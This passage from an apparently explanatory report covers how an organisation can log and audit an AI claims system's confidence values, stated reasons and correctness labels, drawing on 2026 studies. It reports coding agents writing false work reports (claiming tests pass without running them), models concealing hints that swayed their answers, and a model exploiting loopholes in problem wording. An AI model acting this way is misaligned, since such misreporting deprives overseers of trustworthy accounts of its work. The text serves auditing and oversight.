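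The same experiment shows why the event needs a careful definition. The model also answered two problems by exploiting conditions missing from the wording. Its answers were correct for the problems as written, but not as the mathematicians had meant them. Khaitan and colleagues excluded both, but someone with a looser definition of "solved" could have counted them as successes.

### Token probabilities

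A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated after the tokens before it:

p(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | question, t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

If "Not covered." has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, their product is 0.68. A 50-token explanation in which every token has a probability of 0.98 gets 0.36, because each extra token lowers the product. A common correction takes the nth root of the product, where n is the number of tokens. This gives 0.88 for the short answer and 0.98 for the explanation, so the explanation now scores higher. An auditor needs to know whether the software stored the product or the root.

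The probability a model gives an answer also depends on the wording. "Not covered" and "The policy excludes this claim" mean the same thing here, but the model divides probability between them, so it could give the verdict a probability near 1 and still give each wording only a modest one.

The text before the answer can matter even more. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five small open models on four sets of questions, keeping each answer fixed and changing only the text before it when they read the token probabilities. Average confidence was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The ranking of answers also changed, with average AUROC rising from 0.568 to 0.757. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.702, so it ranked answers better than token probabilities read after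 the bare question, but worse than those read after the original prompt.

Written reasoning also makes the answer token's probability less useful as a measure of confidence. If a model writes "therefore the answer should be C" before answering, the token "C" will have a probability close to 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, where they had planned to compare token probabilities with correctness.

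Software can avoid some of these difficulties by showing the model its own answer, asking whether it is true, and reading the probability of the token "True". In the dialogues studied in *Not One Belief* (2026), this value did well at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones. It changed mainly when the user contradicted the model, and hardly at all when the user asked again or agreed. So if a claims handler argued with the system before the software read the value, the record should include that exchange.

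Token probabilities take almost no extra computation, because the model calculates them anyway. They can be hard to get, though, because many suppliers don't provide them.

### Numbers and words that a model states

Of the methods that work with any model, asking for a number takes the least compute, adding only a few tokens to each answer. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked for a letter from A to D and a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 would mean a pure guess.

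Models use a 0 to 100 confidence scale unevenly. When Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models for whole numbers on this scale in *Beyond 0–100*, each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its responses. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 in 68% of cases and was right in 79% of those. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often and was right 85% of the time when it did. An auditor therefore has little reason to treat a 94 differently from a 95.

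A scale from 0 to 20 worked slightly better for every model. GPT-5.2 rose from 0.92 to 0.95 and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0.74 to 0.79 on a measure of how well confidence tracks correctness, adjusted for task difficulty. A scale from 0 to 5 did worse than either. When Dai and Wang raised the bottom of the scale to 60, the models' confidence values stayed clustered near the top instead of spreading over the new range, which suggests that models give some of the numbers out of habit rather than as estimates.

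The wording of the request also affects the confidence value. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reworded the request for the answer and the request for confidence separately. On its robustness measure, where a higher score means steadier values, stated confidence scored 0.986 when the answer request was reworded and 0.913 when the confidence request was reworded. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models were more confident in an answer when the prompt presented it as their own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. If an insurer moves the confidence question into a separate request that begins "A colleague has concluded that…", its confidence values will probably fall even though the judgements haven't changed.

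Some organisations prefer words to numbers. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine models could choose suitable words. Each model received 100 simulated probabilities for an event, such as a flood, and had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. A score from 0 to 1 measured whether stronger phrases went with higher values and whether the model used the whole range of phrases.

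GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for likelihood, and its phrases were on average within eight percentage points of the midpoints that experts assign to them. For certainty it scored only 0.37, or 0.57 when the researchers measured the spread of the probabilities in another way. Like the other models, it mostly used moderate phrases such as "somewhat certain", however close together the probabilities were. It chose the same phrase every time it saw the same input, so repeating the request would not have exposed this problem.

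These models were describing numbers that someone had given them, not their own confidence, so the result doesn't show how well their own hedges match their accuracy. It is still a reason to have the model state a number and have ordinary software convert it to "high" or "low" with a fixed table.

### Agreement among repeated answers

Software can also submit the same question several times, with some randomness in how the model picks tokens, and count how often the answers agree. Suppose the insurer runs request 7,412 ten times. Seven answers are refusals, in phrases such as "not covered" and "the policy excludes this". Two are findings of coverage, and one is a request for more medical records. The software groups the answers by meaning and gives the refusal a confidence of 7/10, or 0.7. If staff had received one of the two findings of coverage, its confidence would be 0.2.

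Comparing exact text would have split the seven refusals into several small groups, so this method needs another step, usually using a second model to check whether two answers mean the same thing. Mistakes in that step affect the confidence value. Semantic entropy, a refinement of this method, also reflects how the other three answers split. It is 1.16 bits for a split of 7, 2 and 1, and 1.36 bits if the last three answers all differ, while the simple share is 0.7 in both cases.

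Ten samples give only a rough value. If the true rate of refusal is 70%, another ten runs could easily produce five or nine refusals. The method also costs about ten times as much as a single answer, which matters more for a long agent task than for a short classification.

Agreement between repeated answers is typically misleading when they all repeat the same mistake. If the search tool retrieves a withdrawn edition of the policy, all ten answers may rely on it and agree. Asking models from different suppliers helps less than it might seem. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave six models from six companies 41 questions about a folder of invented finance and insurance documents. Four or more models failed on 47% of the questions that at least one model got wrong. That share fell to 14% under a provisional, more careful marking, but the failures were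 still correlated.

### Predictors trained on past outputs

The remaining methods use a separate predictor trained on outputs whose outcomes are known. A *probe* is a simple predictor that works on the model's internal state, the long list of numbers it computes while processing the text. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results, and converts the total into a value between 0 and 1:

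confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h))

Here h is the list of internal numbers and w is the list of weights. A probe takes little compute to run, but only someone with access to the model's internals can build one. An outside predictor reads the model's input and output text, including any written reasoning, so it can work with a closed model. If the predictor is a large language model, the organisation has to train and run two such models.

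*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods on one small model's answers to questions that required combining facts from several documents. The model was right 63% of the time. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and the share of right answers.

| Source of the confidence value | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Number stated by the model | 0.37 | 0.50 |
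| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Probe on the internal state | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Separate model reading question and reasoning | 0.07 | 0.66 |

No method was best on both measures. The token probabilities were far too high but ranked the answers best, so correcting their level might make them quite useful. The probe had a low calibration error but hardly separated right answers from wrong ones. It probably gave most answers a value near the average accuracy, much like the model described earlier that always outputs 0.7.

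For an agent, an outside predictor can use the log of the agent's steps: what it searched for, which documents it opened, which tools returned errors, and whether it ran out of time. In one condition of the audit by Sánchez, agents had to find the evidence among many irrelevant documents, and the test software forced an answer when the search budget ran out. GPT-5.6-sol was right in 88% of the 98 answers it gave freely but in only 44% of the 25 forced ones. It stated a confidence below 90 for just five answers in this condition, so at least 20 of the forced answers had a confidence of 90 or more. Sánchez didn't train a predictor, but even a crude one that checked only for an exhausted budget would have picked up a warning sign that was mostly absent from the stated confidence values.

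These predictors learn from whatever outcomes an organisation has and from the behaviour of one version of the agent. If a new version searches twice as often on every task, a predictor that treats frequent searching as a bad sign may mark good work as doubtful.

A company that uses a hosted model, which runs on the supplier's computers, can always ask for a stated number or repeat the question, and it can train an outside predictor if the supplier's terms allow it. It can't build a probe. Whether it can get token probabilities depends on the supplier and the model. Michael and colleagues could get them for GPT-4o, but not for OpenAI's o3 or in usable form for DeepSeek's models. Many suppliers also hide the model's full reasoning, which leaves less text for an outside predictor to use.

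### How well current models do

Michael and colleagues tested 11 models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard material, such as logic puzzles from law school admission tests, and most were underconfident on easy science questions.

The researchers asked models to guess the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and an age they had already reached, and to state the chance that the guess would be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Changing the margin varied the difficulty without changing the type of question. The correct probabilities came from US government life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true chance was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, their average confidence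 was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. Confidence therefore rose with the margin, but by less than the true chance did. Human judgement shows the same pattern, which Michael and colleagues attribute largely to confidence being a noisy signal that responds less to difficulty than accuracy does.

The models trained to reason before answering were much better calibrated on the lifespan questions, with an average calibration error of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the others. All 11 models are now old, so the pattern is more useful to an auditor than the exact figures.

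ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested 15 somewhat newer models on 200 private questions. These covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, words at particular places in well-known books, and facts nobody could know without having been there, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. They used the Brier score, on which lower is better and a guesser who always states 25% would expect 0.1875. The models ranged from 0.103 to 0.367, and five did worse than the guesser. A human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question scored 0.105.

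They conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, because Claude Opus 4.6 had a better Brier score. This is weak evidence, because both scores round to 0.103. The gap between the best and worst scores is much clearer. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score although it was one of the newest models tested, so an insurer that switches to a cheaper model in the same family may get less reliable confidence values.

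The documents in Sánchez's test are closer to those an insurer works with. When the agents had only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence was 98.5, but only 82.9% of its answers were right. Claude Fable 5 gave 97 answers a confidence of 90 or more. Its average confidence on those answers was 94.5, and 94.8% of them were right. Fable 5 was less reliable between 80 and 89, where only 13 of its 20 answers were right.

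Some of GPT-5.6-sol's apparent overconfidence may come from the grading. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because they used an unexpected format for a date or an amount, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million". A more tolerant grader changed 46 verdicts from wrong to right across the six models. Confident mistakes remained common under every grading scheme Sánchez tried.

Newer models' stated confidence isn't reliably better on every task. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that the confidence of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the accuracy of their verdicts more closely than their predecessors' confidence did. But in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), for five of the six frontier models tested, stated confidence either gave no useful information about which answers were right or tended to be higher for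 wrong answers. Average confidence also differed so much between models that a high value mainly reflected which model had produced it.

These results and the underconfidence of Claude Opus 5.5 on the satellite questions described earlier rule out a standard correction, such as subtracting ten points from every stated confidence value.

### How training changes confidence

A language model first learns to predict text, and this stage rewards accurate probabilities for the next token. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, models at this stage are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but later training often makes their calibration worse. One cause is reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

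The simplest reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then scores 0.1 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. The reward also doesn't depend on the model's stated confidence, so a wrong answer given with a confidence of 95 receives no extra penalty.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes how training can change the probabilities themselves. The average reward is the total probability that the model gives to correct answers, so it is highest when that total is 1. The reward doesn't favour spreading probability over several correct answers, so training can push almost all of it onto one. On similar but unfamiliar questions, the model may be just as certain of a wrong answer. In their experiment, training the small model Qwen3-8B this way raised its average confidence from about 0.88 to above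 0.98, and a measure that counts only overconfidence from 0.312 to 0.362.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward. The model states a confidence q between 0 and 1 with its answer, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is Brier's penalty. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
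|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |

The honest 0.7 earns the most. In general, an answer with a chance p of being right earns p² on average if the model states p, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid every penalty by giving deliberately wrong answers with a confidence of zero. Replacing the Brier penalty in the full reward with a logarithmic one, which has no upper limit, can also favor deliberately wrong answers. An honest answer with a 30% chance of being right would then earn about −0.31 on average, less than the 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong.

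On the multi-document questions, this training reduced calibration error to 0.03, compared with 0.37 for the model trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. On other kinds of question, calibration error was still 0.21.

Ma and colleagues are less optimistic about combining accuracy and calibration in one reward. When they tried the method of Damani and colleagues on competition mathematics, calibration improved but accuracy fell. They also prove that, for an overconfident model, the change that most improves accuracy conflicts with the change that most improves calibration. This is consistent with the result of Damani and colleagues that the best possible outcome is both accurate and well calibrated, because a model can still learn more slowly or stop short of that outcome if the two goals interfere during training. Ma and colleagues instead reward the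 reasoning tokens for correctness and the stated-confidence tokens for calibration. In their tests, this kept the accuracy of ordinary training and cut calibration error from 0.435 for the original model to 0.128.

Developers can also bias a model's confidence on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a range of rewards, some favouring underconfidence and others overconfidence, and reports that models tended to learn the corresponding bias. An insurer might prefer an underconfident model for refusals, since it would send more of them to a person.

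These experiments used small models, and customers rarely learn what rewards a supplier used to train a large one. The experiments still show that a single update can improve a model's accuracy and damage its calibration.

### What to store

The insurer uses a hosted model, so its main confidence value will probably be the number the model states. It should store that number exactly as given. In the entry for request 7,412, software had rounded the number to one of three grades and kept only the result, 0.80, so nobody can tell whether the model stated 0.74 or 0.86. If the supplier provides token probabilities, the insurer can store those too, since they take up little space, and decide later whether they are useful. Asking the model ten times about every claim may cost too much, but the insurer could do so for a random sample of a few hundred claims and check whether agreement among the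 answers separates right from wrong better than the stated number does.

Each confidence value needs its own field in the log and a description of the event it refers to. Averaging a stated confidence of 0.95 with an agreement rate of 0.7 would produce a number that nobody could trace back to a method.

The insurer will also want to correct its confidence values once it knows how often the judgements were right. *Recalibration* means adjusting confidence values with a formula fitted to outputs whose outcomes are known. For travel claims, judgements with a confidence of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.60 were right 80%, 65% and 55% of the time, so a simple formula would replace the three values with 0.80, 0.65 and 0.55. If the insurer began doing this in June and stored only the adjusted values, a 0.80 from May and a 0.80 from July would look the same in the log. The May value would be an original 0.80,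 right about 65% of the time, and the July value would be an adjusted 0.95, right about 80% of the time.

Storing the original value, the adjusted value and the formula version together prevents this confusion. It also lets the insurer fit a better formula later and apply it to old claims. This may not be possible with the adjusted values alone, because some formulas turn several original values into the same adjusted one. The entry should also show which value the threshold rule used. With a threshold of 0.90, the system would act automatically on 1,000 of the 2,000 travel judgements if the rule used the original values, and on none if it used the adjusted ones.

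Like a change of method, a change to the prompt that asks for confidence, the scale, the order of questions, or the way the answer is presented to the model starts a new series of values. The experiments by Kim and Kang and by Dai and Wang show that such changes can shift the values, and even their ranking, when the model and its answers stay the same. A calibration figure that pools both series may not describe either one accurately, and applying a formula fitted to the old values may make the new ones worse.

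The insurer can measure how much a new prompt shifts confidence by running both prompts on the same few hundred claims before it switches. If the old prompt gives an average of 0.88 and the new one 0.79, an auditor who later sees confidence drop in that month will know that the claims did not necessarily get harder. The comparison has to use fresh requests with the same documents, and the log should label the test values separately so that nobody mistakes them for values that staff acted on.

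## Recording reasons and testing whether they explain the output

A recorded reason gives a reviewer something to check in an individual case, which a confidence value of 0.80 does not. The refusal in request 7,412 was based on the assumption that the customer's illness began before 3 February, so a reviewer can check the date in the doctor's letter. If the illness began on 20 February, the recorded reason does not support the refusal, whatever the confidence value.

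Reasons also matter when the output is right. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 58-year-old man with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. Two unnamed models work out his CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, a points total that helps doctors decide whether a patient needs drugs to prevent blood clots. He gets one point for high blood pressure and one for diabetes, and a score of 2 means he should have the drugs. Both models answer 2, but one applies each rule to the right fact in his notes while the other makes four mistakes.

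| Mistake | Effect on this patient's score | Patient for whom it could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confuses age with weight and creatinine, a blood measure of kidney function | None | Someone aged 80, who should get two points for age |
| Skips the rule for ages 65 to 74 | None | Someone aged 70, who should get one point |
| Infers high blood pressure from raised creatinine instead of reading it in the notes | None | Someone with high blood pressure and normal creatinine |
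| Merges the rules for vascular disease and sex | None | A woman with vascular disease, who should get two points |

Huang and colleagues write that the errors cancel out, but each error happens to give this man the right number of points. A 70-year-old man with high blood pressure, normal creatinine and no other risk factors should score 2, but the flawed method gives him 0, so he would probably go without the drugs. An auditor who had outcome labels only for patients like the first man would rate the two models equally, but could predict which patients the second model would get wrong by also reading the reasoning.

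That prediction holds only if the written reasoning is how the model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls reasoning *faithful* if it reflects the intermediate information that the model relied on. If the four mistakes were only in the explanation and the calculation was sound, the model might score the 70-year-old correctly. A model could also use a flawed method but give an explanation with no errors. Phillips and colleagues therefore treat the accuracy of an explanation as separate from the accuracy of the decision.

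### Explanations, claim lists and event logs

The easiest way to record a model's reasons is to keep free text, either the reasoning it writes before its answer or an explanation it writes afterwards. This text is the model's own account of its output, and nothing forces that account to match how the model produced the output.

Coding agents' reports of their work can differ from what they actually did. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports that agents had written for real developers and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. They also collected 339 claims that agents had withdrawn or corrected after a user objected, and 69% of those overstated success. In one case, an agent reported that it had fixed an error about missing database tables. Its new code ran but discarded every instruction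 for creating the tables, because each one began with a comment.

A structured list breaks the account into separate claims, each with its source. For request 7,412, the list could have three entries: clause 4.5 of the January 2026 edition excludes illnesses that existed when the customer bought the policy; the illness began before 3 February, according to the doctor's letter; and the file contained no medical records that could confirm the date. If the model writes the list, it is still testimony, but a reviewer can check each entry quickly. The TRACE format described earlier is a more elaborate version.

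The links in such a list need checking too. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Actions with Receipts*, point out that a valid citation and a valid log can belong to different claims, runs or versions of a source. Their design links each claim to the exact passage, the document version and the actions that came before the claim. Software can verify those links before anyone judges whether the passage supports the claim.

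The software around the model, rather than the model itself, writes an entry in an automatic log whenever the system opens a document or calls a tool, so the log is evidence of what the system did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared such logs with the final reports from more than 5,000 coding sessions. The reports mentioned about 9% of the actions, which isn't surprising, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The more worrying cases were reports such as "All tests pass" where the log showed that the agent had searched through the test files but never run them.

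Such a log shows what the system retrieved but not what it relied on, and it is only as reliable as the software that writes it. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-agent, a widely used program for running coding agents. SWE-agent rejects some of the model's replies, such as those that contain several tool calls at once, and it stored neither the rejected reply nor the rejection. As a result, 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs lacked tool calls that the model had made. Most programs did better. Of the study's 365 unaltered logs, 33 would have misled a reader, and nearly all of those came from SWE-agent.

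A hash chain does not help against this. When Dai and colleagues made another program falsify its own log as it ran, the chain verified in all 28 runs. They found 64 of 66 planted changes, with no false alarms on 84 clean logs, by comparing the program's log with a second log that a separate program kept of the traffic between the agent software and the model. The insurer could make a similar comparison if its supplier keeps copies of the requests the supplier receives.

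### Changing the evidence

If the refusal depends on when the illness began, changing that date should change the output. The insurer can copy the claim, change the date in the doctor's letter to one after 3 February, and run the copy. One run isn't enough because the answers vary. In the earlier example, ten runs of request 7,412 produced seven refusals. If ten runs with the altered letter produce one refusal, the date probably matters. If they produce seven again, the stated reason probably doesn't explain the output.

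The test also needs a control. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) pairs each edit that should change the answer with one that shouldn't. The insurer could replace "the illness began" with "the symptoms started" and leave the date alone. If this rewording changes the output as often as a new date does, the system is sensitive to any edit, and the first result is little evidence that it relied on the date.

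In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran this kind of test on six small open models that answered factual questions from retrieved passages and cited them. The researchers picked a number that appeared in both the answer and the passages, such as a year, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. If the model repeated the original number instead of giving the false one, it had answered from memory. Depending on the model, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims came from memory.

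Citations didn't reveal which claims came from memory. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims from memory carried a citation, about the same as for other claims. A common automatic check, in which a second model judges whether the passages support the claim, did no better than chance at finding the claims from memory. In ordinary use, the model's memory usually agrees with the passage, so the citation looks correct.

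The insurer could have this problem without noticing. A model that has seen thousands of travel policies in training might refuse a claim because such policies usually exclude existing illnesses, and then cite clause 4.5. The refusals would be correct until the insurer rewrote clause 4.5 to cover some of those illnesses. The model might then keep refusing claims for them and citing clause 4.5, even though the clause no longer supports the refusals.

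The percentages depend on the size of the edit. For one model, Qwen2.5-7B, the share of claims from memory was 4.6% when the researchers moved a date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years, perhaps because the model rejected implausible dates. An early version of the test left the old number in the passages' titles, which roughly doubled the measured rates. In about a quarter of cases, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave the new number but added that the source looked wrong. An insurer running this test should therefore choose a plausible date and change it everywhere in the file, including on the claim form. Frontier models are far larger than any of these six, so the rates may not apply to them.

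Deleting the letter is a weaker test of whether the date matters, because the model may find the same date elsewhere or rely on memory, but it does show how the system behaves without supporting evidence. *EviScope* (2026) treats abstaining as the correct response to a question whose supporting evidence is missing. The insurer's form allows only "covered" and "not covered", so the system can't abstain and its confidence should fall instead. If it still refuses the claim at 0.80 with no evidence of when the illness began, the 0.80 didn't depend on that evidence.

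### Planting a hint

The evidence test starts from a reason the model gave. A hint test looks for an influence that the model left out. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to one of the options. If the answer switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it:

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning admits the hint / all switched answers

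In the best-known tests, from 2025, researchers gave two reasoning models six kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The 2025 researchers also found that when training led a model to exploit hints more often, its reasoning still mentioned them less than 2% of the time.

In March 2026 Young published a larger version of the test, with 12 open models and 498 questions. The hints always pointed to a wrong option. The models switched to it 10,276 times in response to hints in the text, and their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and also varied with the kind of hint.

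| What the hint claimed | Share admitted |
|---|---|
| The model chose this option in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata gives this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

The two hints that models least often reported using most resemble material found in a claims file, which may well include an earlier decision on the same claim or an expert's opinion. To test whether its model uses such material without reporting it, the insurer could add a handler's note, "this looks like a refusal to me", to copies of a few hundred claims. It would then count how many judgements change and how many of the reasons recorded for those changed judgements mention the note.

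The rise from the 2025 figures isn't good evidence that models have become more honest about their reasons. DeepSeek-R1's figure rose from 39% to 74.8%, but Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the grading was more generous, and the supplier may have updated the model. Grading alone can make a large difference, as a second method scored the same Qwen3.5-27B answers at 98.9% instead of 68.3%. The models tested are also open ones from early 2026 or before, so their rates are a poor guide to the strongest models now in use.

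The most useful result for record keeping is that the admissions appear far more often in the reasoning than in the final answer. By a rough keyword count, the hint appeared in the reasoning in about 87.5% of cases and in the final answer in only 28.6%. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and 0%. An insurer that stores only the explanation shown to its claims handlers would lose most of these admissions, so it should also store the reasoning if the supplier provides it.

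### Removing the reasoning

The remaining test removes the reasoning, or cuts it off partway, and checks whether the answer changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) traces the method to a 2023 study by Lanham and colleagues. According to Young, that study found that the effect of the reasoning on the answer varied a lot from task to task. The effect can also vary between steps in the same piece of reasoning. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced certain flagged steps with text from a different problem. This lowered accuracy by 0.2 percentage points, which could easily be chance, whereas replacing other steps lowered it by about two points.

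In a variant of this test, the auditor inserts an error into the reasoning to see whether it carries through to the answer. This can mislead the auditor if the altered reasoning states an answer. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) reports that models tend to follow an answer that already appears in the text, even over their own correct calculation. For example, if the auditor rewrites the reasoning on a travel claim so that it ends "therefore the claim is not covered", the model may reject the claim only because it copied that line. The auditor should instead alter a step in the middle and leave out the conclusion.

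An unchanged answer shows that the model didn't need to write the reasoning down, but the model may still have gone through the same steps internally. This problem is growing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A company using a hosted model usually can't edit the model's hidden reasoning, though it may be able to switch reasoning off and compare the answers. Changing the evidence is a more practical test for such a company because it requires access only to the inputs and outputs.

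These tests all measure how often a system's stated reasons affect its output across a sample of cases. A later section covers the further problems of replaying a single disputed case.

### Automated review of stored traces

Nobody at the insurer will read the reasoning behind 10,000 judgements, so an AI reviewer will probably have to do most of the reading. In *AgentAudit*, Nag, Sachita and colleagues (2026) built a reviewer that reads the stored trace of an agent's task after the agent has finished. It runs ten checks, including whether the agent chose the right tools, whether the tools returned correct data, and whether the final answer matches that data. If a flight search returns a fare of $5,000 and the agent reports $1,000, the reviewer attributes the error to the agent. If someone has tampered with the search tool and the agent accurately reports the false fare it returns, the reviewer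 attributes the error to the tool.

Each AgentAudit check gives a score from 0 to 100 and a confidence from 0 to 100. The confidence is an estimate of how reliable AgentAudit's score is, based on the agreement between fixed rules, comparisons of meaning and AI judges. It doesn't measure the agent's confidence. For request 7,412, the system's confidence of 0.80 is about whether the policy covers the claim, while a reviewer checking the reason record might be 95% sure that the doctor's letter doesn't support the stated date. The reviewer's confidence therefore needs its own calibration check against human verdicts.

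The published test of AgentAudit was small, covering five models on nine tasks with one run of each. Claude Sonnet 5 got the highest average score, 95.1 out of 100, but it was also the judge. On a harmless trip-planning task that served as a control, the reviewer classed both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5 as having knowingly carried out a malicious instruction, although it gave them scores of 90 and 91. AgentAudit compares tool outputs with correct answers hidden in its test environments, but an insurer has no such answers when a claim comes in.

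Other studies have compared AI reviewers with people, and the results differ widely. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, judge whether the log supported agents' claims. It accepted 67% of a sample of 99 claims, while a person reading the same logs accepted 36%. Yang and colleagues got much better results from GPT-6 Astra with a checklist of common kinds of false claim. It scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed problems and false alarms, about 13 points more than without the checklist. Both studies drew on the same public collection of coding sessions, so the stronger model and the checklist probably explain much of the gap, though the reviewers' tasks were not identical. The insurer should have people check about a hundred of its own reviewer's verdicts before relying on the rest.

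### Why unfaithful reasons are still worth keeping

Stated reasons are still worth storing, because a reviewer can check their claims about the world without knowing what caused the output. If clause 4.5 excludes existing illnesses and the customer fell ill in January, the refusal is justified even if the model actually based it on a handler's note. But the refusal has no basis if the customer fell ill on 20 February, even if the model did rely on the wrong date.

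An auditor can use named assumptions in the same way, by searching the log for every travel judgement that assumed an illness began before the customer bought the policy, then comparing a sample with the doctors' letters. If the assumption is often false, the insurer can find the affected customers without waiting for them to appeal. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *From Consumption to Reflection*, propose a trail of assumptions that covers the human user's reasoning as well as the model's. In the insurer's case, the trail would include what the handler assumed when accepting the refusal.

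A reason record can also show what information the system lacked. *ClaimReceipt* (2026) puts claims into a form that software can check, so that missing evidence can't lead unnoticed to a positive conclusion. The insurer's software could require a source for the date an illness began and, if there is none, send the claim to a handler with that field marked "not found".

A fluent explanation may make reviewers too confident. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite user studies in which an interface designed to help people find errors in agents' work raised users' confidence more than their accuracy. The risk is lower for a handler who has to open the doctor's letter and enter the date than for one who reads a well-written paragraph and clicks "accept".

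Reasons that are true but don't determine the output are also a poor guide to future cases. The insurer should therefore store the results of its evidence and hint tests with the model and prompt versions it tested. It should repeat the tests after each change, because the results, like calibration figures, may not hold for the next version.

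## Finding out which outputs were right

A log of confidence values can't be used to audit performance until someone finds out which outputs were right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that the standard calibration measures need both a confidence value and a judgement of whether the output was correct, for each output. The software produces the confidence value automatically, but the judgement takes someone's time, often comes months later, and can be wrong.

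The insurer also has to decide what "right" means. Suppose the customer in request 7,412 responds to the refusal with hospital records showing that the illness began on 20 February, after the customer bought the policy. The policy did cover the claim, so the refusal was wrong. But if the doctor's letter, the only evidence the system had, gave a January date, the refusal was a correct reading of the file. The insurer can store both labels, because one shows how often customers lost money they were owed and the other shows how well the system read its documents. It should score the confidence value only against the event the value described.

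### Later events, appeals and overrides

The best labels come from events that nobody involved in the decision controls, such as whether it rained. But many decisions change the event that would have shown whether they were right. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied 2,497 patients hospitalized after cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors withdrew or limited life support, or another fatal complication intervened, so nobody can know whether the patient would have woken up. Earlier researchers often counted such deaths as failures to recover. A model trained on those labels largely learns to predict when doctors will withdraw or limit life support, and it scores well when tested against them.

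Insurance has milder cases of this. If an insurer refuses to pay for an operation abroad and the customer flies home without it, nobody learns whether the operation was urgent.

Someone independent usually reads the file carefully before ruling on an appeal, but appeals reveal only wrongful refusals. Customers don't appeal against payments they weren't entitled to, so a system could wrongly approve hundreds of claims without losing an appeal. Insurers also settle some disputes because arguing would cost more than the claim. A settlement doesn't establish that the refusal was wrong, so it needs its own code in the log.

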